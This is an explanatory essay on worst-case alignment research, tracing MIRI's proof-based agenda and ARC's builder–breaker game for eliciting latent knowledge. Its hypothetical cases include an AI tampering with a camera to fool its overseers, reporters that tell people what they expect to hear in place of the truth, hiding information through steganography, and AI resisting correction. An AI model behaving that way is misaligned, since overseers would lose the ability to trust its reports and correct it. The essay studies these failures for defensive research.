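# Worst-case builder–breaker reasoning in AI alignment and its debt to the search for proofs

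## What did proof-seeking alignment ask for, and what did it give up?

AI alignment research tries to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Some researchers reason from the worst case, rejecting a proposed method once anybody can tell a coherent story in which it fails, even an unlikely one. The clearest version is the builder–breaker game, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, set out in 2021. One player proposes a way to train an AI, and the other looks for a case in which the method fails. Before that, for about a decade, a small group of researchers hoped for something stricter. They looked for mathematical results about the goals of an advanced AI, and above all for a way to prove that it would keep them.

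Proof-seeking alignment centred on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring better morals. As MIRI (2024) recounts in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky decided that he had been completely wrong about this, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of giving such an AI good goals.

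### What MIRI wanted to prove

An AI that is good at AI research could rewrite its own program, and the new version could rewrite itself again. In a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (published in 2008), Yudkowsky (2006) answered the common objection that such an AI would break any constraint its makers had placed on it. He argued that being able to change one's goals is not a motive for changing them. For example, he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die. But an AI could still change its goals by mistake, and he proposed to guard against that with a method borrowed from chip makers.

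A manufacturer cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors once it has shipped, so engineers prove the design correct beforehand. A human chooses the intermediate steps of the proof, a theorem-proving program fills in the formal argument between them, and a simple verifier checks each line. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI able to both choose the steps and fill in the argument might remain "knowably stable in its goals" through a large number of self-modifications. He offered this as one possible way and deferred the details.

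Why proof, and not very thorough testing? Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, imagined an AI that has to make a million changes to its code, one after another, without a single catastrophic one. Suppose each change carries an independent risk of one in a million. The chance that at least one of them goes wrong is then about 63 per cent, and to push it down to 1 per cent the risk per change has to fall to about one in a hundred million. No plausible amount of testing establishes a figure like that. A machine-checked proof behaves differently, because its reliability does not wear away with length: as Yudkowsky put it in the chapter, ten billion steps are as safe as ten. (The other side of this is that a mistake in the axioms spoils all the steps together.)

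The idea also depended on people building AI whose design they understood. Henry Rice proved that no general method can tell what function an arbitrary program computes. Yudkowsky explained that engineers can still build chips that multiply reliably because they restrict themselves to designs they understand. A civil engineer can likewise design a bridge that carries 30 tons without being able to tell whether an arbitrary structure would. Yudkowsky had little patience with researchers who expected intelligence to emerge from a neural network without knowing why it should, and he compared them to alchemists.

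In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried to state the problem formally in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats down the generations like tiles on a floor. Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, helped refine the work at a MIRI workshop in November 2012.

The most straightforward formalism ran into the Löbian obstacle. In this formalism, a parent agent acts only on what it can prove in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules, and considers building a child that works the same way. The parent cannot foresee what the child will do, since the child may be cleverer. It knows only that the child will take an action after proving in T that the action is safe. To approve the child, the parent must therefore infer, inside T, "this action is safe" from "T proves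 that this action is safe". Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, blocks this step. By the theorem, if T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", then T can already prove S. If T could prove that implication for every sentence S, it would therefore prove every sentence, including the false ones. So a parent with a consistent T cannot vouch in general for a child that reasons as it does. It can vouch for a child with a weaker system, but that child can in turn vouch only for weaker children, and after enough rewrites the system has no strength left.

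The obstacle applies to agents that demand proof before they act, so one way past it is to require less than proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason in probabilities. Armstrong had no positive result, but they sketch some basic ones for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. Work on tiling therefore continues, though without the parent's deductive certainty about the child.

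### How much a proof could have covered

People often took MIRI to be promising a provably safe AI. In October 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, published a correction, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. His main example comes from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption scheme could also factor a large number. Factoring large numbers seems to be hard, so cryptographers called the scheme "provably secure". Muehlhauser gave three reasons he thought the phrase was misleading.

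Rabin's theorem shows that breaking his scheme is at least as hard as factoring. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so the scheme's security rests on the assumption that it is.

A security proof also depends on what it assumes the attacker can do. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker can break Rabin's scheme by tricking the user into decrypting a text of the attacker's choosing. To encrypt a message in Rabin's scheme, one squares it and keeps the remainder on division by n, the product of two secret primes. To decrypt, one takes a square root, and there are normally four to choose from. The attacker picks a number r, squares it and gets the user to decrypt the result. About half the time, the root that comes back is neither r nor its negative, and the greatest common divisor of n and the difference between the two roots is then one of the secret primes. The attack uses the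 same link between square roots and factoring that the proof relies on. The theorem was correct, but it did not consider an attacker who could get the user to decrypt chosen texts. Such proofs also don't usually consider an attacker who measures the power the computer draws while it decrypts, and Muehlhauser noted that some systems have been broken that way too.

His last reason is that proofs can be wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a new kind of digital signature with a four-page proof of its security. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the signature was easy to break, and the proof turned out to contain an error.

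Muehlhauser applied the same doubts to AI. Nobody can be fully sure that a formal specification of "friendliness" captures everything people care about, or that the formal reasoning contains no mistakes. He thought the specification was much harder to get right for AI than for computer security, because it takes a good deal of philosophy. Yudkowsky had seen the danger of a wrong specification early. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, his paper on what goals to give an AI, mentions a project whose AI improves itself by deduction, with a nearly 100 per cent chance of success at every step, but preserves a property that does not do what its programmers think it does.

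So the institute's claims were narrower than their reputation. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that no one can guarantee the results of an agent's actions in the world, but that it may be possible to guarantee what the agent is trying to do. Their example was the chess computer Deep Blue. Inspecting its program cannot show that it will beat Garry Kasparov, but might show that it searches for winning positions and not for losing ones. Muehlhauser looked for any use of the words "provably friendly" by Yudkowsky and found none, although a reader later sent him some near misses, among them "provably correct Friendly AI" from 2008. He also reprinted a 2005 mailing-list comment in which Yudkowsky said that the critical property of a proof is that even a long one adds no independent sources of failure. Yudkowsky did not think a proof gave certainty, because the axioms might be inconsistent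 for all anyone knows.

MIRI did claim that proof is necessary. In Muehlhauser's summary of the institute's message, "If we prove it correct, it might work", and without a proof it definitely will not. His post gives no real argument for the second claim, which is much stronger than the first. A footnote softens it by allowing that engineers might verify only the top layer of control in an AI.

### The retreat

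MIRI abandoned this work gradually. From 2013, by its own account, it concentrated on what it called agent foundations, the theory of idealised reasoners. The agenda it published in 2014, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, lists the problem of trusting a smarter successor as one of four topics under reliable agents. It also has a section on designs that tolerate error, which would have been of little use to anyone who expected a proof to settle the matter.

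In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to new, more engineering-heavy research. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Nate Soares explained that even the older problems had never been meant as direct instructions for building an aligned AI. Their purpose was "deconfusion", which meant becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. The new research was to pursue the same end through software and experiment, and it included a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the method by which nearly all modern AI systems learn. Soares also reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, and he promised a paper on it, though perhaps not soon.

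Two years later he wrote, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, that the project begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI gave the project up partly because the work was going too slowly to meet the field's deadline. The project was an attempt to find a new basis for machine learning, though his statement is sometimes taken to mean that the search for proofs had ended. The agent-foundations team stayed the same size over the next two years, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

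The larger change came in 2023, when MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* attributed the change to growing pessimism that anyone would solve alignment in time, and to somewhat more hope that governments might agree to halt the development of frontier AI. MIRI never announced that its old aim was impossible. Others have since taken up formal verification again, as in *Provably safe systems* (2023).

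### Three parts of the demand

A proof offers three things that a person worried about AI might want. First, it covers every case that the stated assumptions allow, so it must rule out even one bad change to the code in a million. Second, it starts from stated premises, so a doubter can identify the axiom or the line of the specification that looks wrong. Third, it gives certainty, because the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true.

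A method can have some of these properties without the others. The Miller–Rabin test checks whether a large number is prime by testing it against randomly chosen numbers. For every odd composite number, at most a quarter of the possible trials fail to expose it, so the chance that it passes twenty independent trials is below one in a trillion. The test covers every case and its premises are explicit, but its verdict that a given number is prime is only very probable. A safety report, by contrast, may state its premises carefully but cover only the cases that somebody happened to examine.

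MIRI had always been less committed to certainty than to the other two parts. Yudkowsky disclaimed absolute certainty in 2005, and Muehlhauser did so again in 2013. Experience with mathematics supports them. In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Gwern repeats a remark by Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, that most of the new results he saw were true but perhaps half of the proofs were plainly wrong. The evidence is anecdotal, as Gwern admits, and it concerns proofs checked by humans, whereas the chip makers' method has a machine do the checking. Still, it suggests that a published theorem about an AI's goals would deserve much less than total confidence. The other two parts both make sense without a proof.

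### Worst cases, and what they range over

A worst-case standard differs from an average-case one in covering every case. Consider a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into kinds, which errs once in 10,000 ordinary inputs. An average-case standard is based on that rate, which is excellent for sorting holiday photographs. But an opponent who picks the input needs only one error, and has a 95 per cent chance of finding one within 30,000 tries by testing ordinary inputs at random. The classifier therefore fails a worst-case standard, and would still fail if it erred once in a billion inputs. The average also depends on the source of the inputs, so someone who measured one error in 10,000 on daylight photographs has learned little about photographs taken at night.

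A claim that a system is safe "in the worst case" means little until one specifies which cases it covers. The most familiar cases are the inputs that a system receives. Rivest's attacker, for example, chooses the text that the user decrypts. The cases can also be circumstances of use, such as who can see the error messages, whether somebody has put a meter on the power line, and what the owner connects the system to. A proof about a program's inputs and outputs can hold for every input and still not cover what the meter reveals.

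For trained systems, whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than rules a designer wrote, the worst case must also be sought among the models that training might produce. Training usually starts from random parameters and adjusts them step by step until the errors on the examples are small. Usually a great many settings of the parameters fit the examples equally well. For example, the curves y = x and y = x² both pass through the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), but at x = 10 one gives 10 and the other 100. Which setting training reaches depends on the random starting point, the order of the data and the biases of the method, for instance towards functions that are simple for the network to represent. Reasoning from the worst case means asking what would happen if training produced the worst of the models that fit the examples.

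MIRI had this worry by 2018 and used evolution to illustrate it. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, and it produced humans, who like ice cream and use birth control. Soares feared that gradient descent might likewise produce a system with internal aims quite different from the ones its makers had selected for. The analogy gives no estimate of how often this would happen, but it does show a difference from chip making. Chip makers can prove things line by line about a single design they already have, while a researcher who proposes a way of training an AI has to answer for models that do not exist yet.

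## How does the builder–breaker game work?

ARC uses the game to examine such models on paper before anyone trains them. The fullest description of the game is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of ARC and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. They play nine rounds on a single problem, which they introduce with a toy example.

### The SmartVault

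The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. Its owners can watch the room through a camera, but the vault has too many sensors and actuators for any human to work out how best to use them, so they train an AI to run it. The core of this AI is a predictor, which takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video scores well.

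The search scores actions by how good the camera picture looks, so a sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can score as well as one that stops a thief. The owners could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on that, because it may stop working once the AI plans well enough, and the owners would have to keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the AI meant to guard it.

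But if the predictor correctly forecasts a reassuring picture after a theft, its computation presumably contains the information that the camera no longer shows the room. ELK is the problem of extracting that information. The researchers attach a second output to the network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the reporter truthfully answered "no", the owners could reject a plan without understanding how the trick worked.

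### The rules

A round has five steps.

1. The builder proposes a strategy for training the reporter.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, which specifies how the predictor works inside and how the humans who label the data reason.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in this case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's story is implausible, either by asking for details until a contradiction turns up or by showing that training would find the good reporter after all.

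If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find another test case; if the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy, although the builder often gets a chance to improve the description of the good reporter first. The aim is a strategy for which nobody can think of a counterexample despite trying hard. A builder's win is always provisional, since somebody may think of a counterexample later. Christiano and colleagues hoped to end with either a strategy that works on paper and is ready for real experiments, or a test case so hard to solve that it undermines the intuition that ELK should be possible.

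The players rarely write everything out. The breaker first tries to defeat a whole family of strategies with one story, and the builder fills in details only if the breaker has difficulty. Both sides must be able to be more precise when asked, much as a mathematician may leave a proof informal if she expects she could formalise it.

### The first round

The builder starts with the strategy most people would try, which is to train the reporter on clips that humans can label reliably. To produce these clips, a weak AI runs the vault for a while, doing only things that people can follow and tampering only in obvious ways. The builder hopes that a reporter trained on questions about these clips will also answer honestly about clips in which humans can't tell what happened. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight because the predictor already has some understanding of the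 situation, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

For the test case, the breaker assumes that the predictor makes its predictions with a Bayes net, a diagram of how uncertain facts depend on each other. Each fact is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node also has a rule that gives its probabilities once the nodes pointing to it are known. A tiny net for the vault might have arrows from "a robber enters" to "the diamond is gone" and "the camera is covered", and from both of those to "the video shows a diamond". Inference means fixing the observed nodes and calculating new probabilities for all the others. It also works against the direction of the arrows, so a video of an empty pedestal makes a robber more likely. The predictor's net is far larger and may include facts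 like the voltage on a wire. The humans have a different net, and they answer questions by inference from the video and the actions.

The builder hopes the reporter will be the direct translator. Suppose the human net has one node for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor's net has a node for each point in space that records what is there. The direct translator goes through the points until it finds the diamond and sets the human node to match, so a fake picture on the camera doesn't change its answer.

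The breaker's bad reporter is the human simulator. It takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, runs them through a copy of the human net, and gives the answer a person would reach by watching.

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, because the humans understood all the training clips. They therefore have the same training loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Labelling mistakes would favour the human simulator, which copies them, but Christiano and colleagues mostly set mistakes aside because the strategy can fail even with perfect labels. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes the AI as choosing between the two for "inscrutable AI reasons", or by the flip of a coin.

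Suppose both reporters answer all 10,000 training questions correctly. Later a stronger AI runs the vault, and in 50 of the new clips it tampers with the camera in a way that no human could see. The direct translator flags all 50 and the human simulator flags none. The owners could not have told from the training scores which reporter they had. Holding back some of the easy clips for a final test would not have helped, since both reporters would have passed that too.

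The builder can object that no real model is a tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues agree, and expect real predictors to mix many kinds of reasoning. But the test case is logically consistent and physically possible, and it would be odd for a strategy that works on messy predictors to fail on a tidy one. They also suspect that messiness would make honest reporting harder, though the breaker can win the round without relying on this guess about systems that nobody had yet built.

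### What the breaker has to show

To give a counterexample, the breaker must argue that the model understood the question, that its answer was clearly wrong, and that it knew the right answer. A model understands "Is the diamond in the room?" if, for instance, it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what those words mean. To be clearly wrong, the answer should concern something concrete and not a borderline case. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a clear case, while a thief replacing its atoms one by one over many years is a borderline one. The best evidence that the model knew the right answer is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event when its reporter, asked whether the event happened, answers that it did not.

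Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge. They list some signs that a model knows a fact, for example that a feature of its computation reliably tracks the fact and helps the model to predict, but they ultimately rely on human judgement. They think this is good enough for now because the strategies they examine fail so plainly that nobody would argue about what counts as knowledge. They also exclude questions that rest on a confused human concept. If people believe that miasma causes flu, a wrong answer about miasma would not be a convincing counterexample.

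Readers who played the game argued about what counts as knowledge. In the comments on Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, one reader proposed matching the machine's states of the world to human ones by comparing what each would predict about future observations. The other player replied with a counterexample in which the AI has connected the camera and the actuators to a box that simulates the world as humans imagine it. From then on, the tampered state predicts exactly the same observations as the innocent one, so the method treats the two as the same. The reader answered that a model which predicts the same things in both states no longer has latent knowledge of the difference. The other player disagreed, because the model had caused the tampering and had reasoned about it to predict the result. The informal notion of knowledge therefore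 does not always settle a round quickly, and the fifth step is for disputes like this one.

### Better data, and what it may cost

Training could not rule out the human simulator in the first round because every label came from people who only watched. The builder next proposes having a trusted person run the vault, try to fool the watchers, and label the clips afterwards. For example, the camera's software might have a hundred flaws that a human could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

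So the breaker proposes a better simulator. It still reasons in the human net, but as thoroughly as it can, so it considers all hundred flaws. It does as well as the direct translator on the training clips. It fails later, when the AI exploits something missing from the human net, such as a fact about transistors that lets the AI corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people.

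The builder then proposes that people learn about transistors, using AI assistants that help humans do science. This would let an operator use and label tricks that no unaided human would understand. Researchers have suggested several ways to make such assistants trustworthy, mostly by breaking hard tasks into pieces small enough for a human to check. Christiano and colleagues assume these methods work, because they think the builder's strategy fails even if they do.

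The breaker replies that there is no particular reason why gradient descent and human science should need the same amount of computation to reach the same knowledge. Gradient descent can improve a predictor through changes that nobody can follow, while science proceeds by steps that people understand. For example, a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a model that can explain why a given protein folds as it does. If the same is true of the SmartVault's predictor, the training budget will run out while the humans still understand less than the predictor. A reporter that simulates the best-informed humans the budget allows will then pass training and miss any tampering that those humans would miss.

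This counterexample works only because Christiano and colleagues require a solution to be competitive with the "unaligned benchmark", the model that somebody would train without trying to make it honest. The honest version may use only a little more computation in training, must run in about the same time and must do the original job about as well. Ideally, the extra computation should also grow more slowly than the benchmark's. For example, using invented figures, if the predictor costs $100 million to train, a method that adds $5 million would qualify, but one that adds $10 billion of assisted science would not, even if it never failed.

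Without the limit on cost, the builder would have a good answer here. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the rules of a contest held soon after the report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it expects that humans could eventually understand everything the predictor does, given enough time or assistance. ARC sets the limit because, if planners like the SmartVault's AI turn out to be very effective, people will have strong incentives to build them, and a far more expensive safe version would do little to remove those incentives.

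The builder next proposes using the efficiency of gradient descent to help humans predict better. In a speculative scheme called imitative generalisation, a computer searches through the changes that people could make to their own Bayes net and picks the one that would let them predict best. An operator who has adopted this net can then run the vault and label the clips. But the best net may contain no node for "diamond" or "robber". The operator could then predict the video very well and still be unable to say whether anyone had stolen anything.

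Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us the code for a simulation of our universe. We could run it and watch ourselves walking around, but we would still have to find out which parts of the code correspond to the things we know. They call this problem ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things a model uses to describe the world. Human inspection might solve it, because the right correspondence could be obvious once somebody found it. But they wanted a procedure that would recognise it for any Bayes net the breaker might propose, and they did not have one. Simply searching for a reporter that fits the labelled examples could still produce a human simulator.

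### Penalties for the wrong reporter

Since better labels had not been enough to separate the two reporters, the builder starts to look inside them. The usual tool is a regulariser, a penalty added to the loss for some property of the model itself:

total loss = error on the questions + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Both reporters answer the training questions perfectly, so their scores differ only in the penalty. The builder needs some property that makes the human simulator score worse than the other reporter.

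A penalty on complexity can fail to rule out the human simulator. It looks promising because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think about the world, while the direct translator needs only the definitions of their concepts in the predictor's terms. But the human model stays the same size as the predictor grows, and the definitions may not. Christiano and colleagues give an example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The predictor follows individual cells, while the humans see only the total number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. To translate, the reporter must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The example assumes that the human rules for how objects behave grow more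 slowly. With large enough objects, the simulator is therefore simpler than the translator, and the penalty favours it. These growth rates are assumed rather than proved, but the breaker needs only a consistent story.

Another idea is to penalise computation time. The human simulator has to do inference through the human net for every question, while the direct translator might just look up what the predictor has already worked out. The breaker again makes the predictor bigger. If it has ten trillion nodes, the translator may have to look through a great many of them, whereas the simulator's work need not grow. The builder can fairly reply that inference cannot always be fast, since nobody can quickly infer the contents of a well-encrypted message. But the direct translator could not answer questions about the message either, so such questions don't help to tell the two apart. The builder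 would need training questions that are hard for the simulator and easy for the translator. Christiano and colleagues had no such dataset but could not rule one out, and this counterexample left them more hopeful than the earlier ones.

The builder can also use the fact that the predictor computes the final video last. The human simulator needs that video, while the direct translator needs only the diamond's location. So the builder penalises the reporter for all the computation that went into whatever it reads. Suppose a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips. The direct translator can report the theft as soon as it happens, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether people will notice the rip.

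To defeat this, the breaker changes the robber's plan so that the robber first rigs the camera to always show a diamond, then steals the real one only if the theft is certain to go unnoticed. Once the camera is rigged, it is clear what the humans will believe, but not yet whether the robber will steal anything. A reporter can save time by answering as soon as it can tell either that the diamond is safe or that the humans will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training clips, training may favour it, and the reporter would then call the diamond safe when it isn't.

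Another penalty relies on a translator working with only one particular predictor. If the meanings of the predictor's nodes changed, the translator would output gibberish, but the human simulator would still work because it reads only the nodes for the video. The builder therefore penalises reporters that work with many different predictors. The breaker responds with a human simulator that has memorised the right predictor, checks for it, and outputs nonsense if it finds any other. Memorising the predictor takes extra parameters, but perhaps not many, because even a large predictor may have a short description. For example, a model of physics can track a huge number of atoms by applying the same few laws to all of them.

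The last proposal is to look for inconsistencies across many clips. Suppose some innocent-looking feature of the vault's actions helps to corrupt the camera. When the feature is present, the predictor gives a 49 per cent chance of hidden tampering and a 1 per cent chance that the vault really stops the thief, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. Humans see the feature but don't know what it does, and they give each explanation a 1 per cent chance. When they see a safe-looking diamond, they therefore consider the two about equally likely. The human simulator then reports a 25 per cent chance of tampering and a 25 per cent chance of a successful defence, but hardly any chance of both. If the events were independent, both would happen about 6 per cent of the time. This negative correlation comes from the way humans explain what they see, and the direct translator's answers do not have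 it. A penalty for such correlations should therefore count against the simulator.

The breaker replies with a reporter that works out how the simulator would answer and then adjusts the answers until they pass the test. It is unclear whether this takes less computation than honest translation. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check might still give honest translation a large advantage.

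In the contest rules, the Alignment Research Center describes a general approach for the breaker, which is to assume that "you get what you train for". Whatever loss the builder chooses, the breaker considers a model that selects its outputs purely to minimise that loss. The adjusted simulator is an example. The builder must then explain why training would not produce such a model, or why the strategy works even if it does.

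No strategy in the report survives all the test cases, although the penalties based on time and consistency come closest. Christiano and colleagues were no longer sure that there was a fundamental difficulty rather than a series of technical ones. They disagreed about the odds that a worst-case solution to ELK exists, which Christiano himself put at perhaps 50 per cent.

### Which stories count

Some of these stories are far-fetched, and Christiano and colleagues say so about a few of them. They still count because the training strategy must work however the predictor reasons. ARC wanted strategies that would hold no matter how far models were scaled up or what they learned. The breaker therefore only has to show that training could produce a human simulator, whereas an average-case standard would require finding out how often it does.

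The breaker cannot tell just any consistent story. Christiano and colleagues refuse to consider a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because they think realistic regularisation would deal with it. They also don't let the breaker assume that perfect inference is always feasible, since the world contains encrypted messages. In practice, the breaker may use any case the players find plausible, even if it is unlikely. Unlike a proof, the game has no list of axioms that fixes these cases in advance, so players who disagree about what is plausible have to argue it out.

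### The 2022 prize

In early 2022 ARC opened the game to the public, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. To win, a proposal had to handle all the counterexamples described so far, so that the breaker would need to add something new to the test case, but it did not have to solve ELK. In the first round, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded $274,000 in total, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. No one won the $50,000 prize, which ARC had promised for an idea that was new to it and either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break.

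Some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary with what is happening. If two clips look identical but the diamond is safe in only one, the human simulator gives the same answer for both, while the direct translator gives different answers. The breaker responds with a reporter that picks randomly among the explanations a human would find consistent with the video, using the predictor's internal state as its source of randomness. Its answers vary as required but are unrelated to the truth. ARC gave the best of these proposals only honourable mentions because they did not require a new kind of counterexample.

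Others suggested training the reporter to be useful to another AI, such as one that has to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. Honest answers should carry a lot of useful information, but a dishonest reporter can hide information in its choice of words (steganography). Entrants responded by restricting the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other. The breaker then had to find somewhere else to hide the information, such as in claims about the dark side of the moon, which nothing else in the answers constrains. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption and awarded prizes to the proposals that forced the breaker to make it.

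Several proposals relied on continuity. For example, a robber might put a fake screen in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. What happens in the room is almost the same as on the ninth attempt, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Training could penalise such jumps if there were a way to tell when the world has changed only a little. The obvious test is whether the predictor's internal state has changed only a little, but this fails if the predictor describes the world in something like sentences, because adding the word "not" barely changes the description but greatly changes the world it describes.

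Another family of strategies trains reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors. For a very simple predictor, honest translation may be the easiest way to answer, and each later reporter would then need only a small update. The Alignment Research Center connects this with a common optimistic view among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. The counterexample is a predictor that develops a second, quite different way of predicting. An honest reporter would need a whole new translator for the second method, even while the predictor hardly uses it, and adding a human simulator may be simpler. The resulting reporter is honest about what the predictor works out in the old way and simulates humans for the rest.

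In a last proposal, the predictor hands part of its work to a helper AI that reasons with the human net. The builder hopes that the predictor would have to describe the situation honestly to get useful help. The breaker imagines that the predictor instead describes a fictitious room with a computer in the corner whose output is very important. The helper then works out what that computer will produce, which is a calculation the predictor needed.

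Many of these counterexamples assume that the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. If so, the breaker can add a random choice or a disguise to the simulator, and the result will still be simpler and faster than the direct translator. ARC lists this assumption among the features of the hard case. It does not estimate how often real models have those features, and the game does not require such an estimate. The game therefore gives some evidence that the assumption is hard to get around, but almost none about how often it is true.

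ARC was also surprised by how similar the proposals were. Most took approaches that it had already considered. ARC may have found most of the natural ideas, but starting from its report and list of counterexamples would also have made the entrants' proposals more alike. ARC judged the contest itself, and admitted to making fuzzy judgement calls and applying slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves.

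In the comments on the results, Mark Xu put the chance of a full worst-case solution at maybe one in three. He wrote that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not revealed any core obstruction. He did not expect ARC to settle for an easier version of the problem until it found a counterexample that showed why the original was impossible. One reader thought this was a mistake. The reader argued that data generally leave a model underdetermined, so a solution has to assume something about the model's structure, which it cannot do if it has to work for every model.

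## Why demand the worst case if no proof is expected?

Some months before the ELK report, Christiano wrote that he did not expect a proof at the end, so the prospect of one does not explain why ARC is unwilling to settle for an easier problem. His *My research methodology* (2021) gives his reasons for working from the worst case anyway.

Christiano wants to rule out only egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives its makers and resists their attempts to correct it. An AI that misreads an instruction doesn't count. Most ways of preventing egregious misalignment depend on facts about what neural networks learn, how they behave in new situations, and how both change as the networks grow. Christiano thinks it should be possible to avoid deception however those facts turn out. He therefore looks for a competitive training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story that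 ends in egregious misalignment.

### What the worst case makes easier

Christiano admits this is a much higher bar, and perhaps an impossible one. But he thinks it could make the research easier in some ways.

One reason is speed, because it often takes less work to think of a single way a method could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. A commenter on the post found this misleading, because a solution has to survive every plausible story, and the commenter suspected that nobody could establish that without understanding the method's behaviour. Christiano replied that researchers can alternate quickly between proposing methods and finding failures for as long as failures are easy to think of, which he expected to be a good while.

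Another commenter described the loop in logical terms. The researcher wants to show that there is a strategy x such that, for every plausible world y, x is safe in y. This claim is hard to settle because it combines "there is" with "for every". Counterexample-guided methods, which computer scientists use to write and check programs, split it into two alternating searches. The first looks for a strategy that is safe in all the bad worlds found so far. The second looks for a new world in which that strategy fails, which is then added to the list. For a small program, a computer can stop once a solver reports that no counterexample exists. The breaker has no such solver and stops when nobody has any more ideas.

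Christiano also likes the worst case because it lets him work on toy examples: a method that must always work must work there too. Many people doubt that this is useful, because no real network will simply simulate physics or deduce things from a list of axioms. He replies that he has not seen an alignment scheme that works only if the model is complicated. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have some part that is easy to understand, but less likely to have every part be easy to understand. He thinks a scheme could plausibly work for simple reasoning and fail for complex reasoning, in which case he would solve the simple cases and then move on to the harder ones.

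Finally, a strategy that does not depend on the empirical facts has a good chance of working in the future, even if nobody knows what AI will look like by then or how fast it will arrive. Christiano and colleagues apply this to the SmartVault, saying that if extra cameras did keep the diamond safe, that would be "at best an empirical contingency". The owners might find out too late that the cameras no longer kept it safe, since with a human simulator the first visible error may be the theft itself. Christiano had already argued in February 2018 that powerful systems may quickly do irreversible damage if they fail catastrophically, which makes this matter more for them than for vaults.

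None of this shows that the bad cases are likely. The Alignment Research Center told entrants to its contest that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

### What would count as winning

Christiano sees a 25–50 per cent chance of finding a strategy that looks as if it works, meaning one for which he and others can't come up with a plausible story of egregious misalignment. The best outcome would be a precise algorithm that nobody can break on paper.

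He would also count learning why the search had failed as a victory. If every algorithm looks doomed, he tries to combine the separate failure stories into one account of why alignment might be impossible. Such an account could identify a simple hard case, or an extra assumption about the world that any working method would need. Somebody could then check whether the assumption is true.

His confidence that one of these will happen comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where he finds that people surprisingly often either solve a problem or get a clear picture of why they can't. One exception is P versus NP, the unsettled question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Even there, researchers have shown why it is hard to prove that the problems are hard. Christiano grants that alignment is a much less precise problem than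 these, and he calls the basis of his estimate "a soup of optimistic intuitions". The number is best read as his reason for working on the problem, not as a forecast with much evidence behind it.

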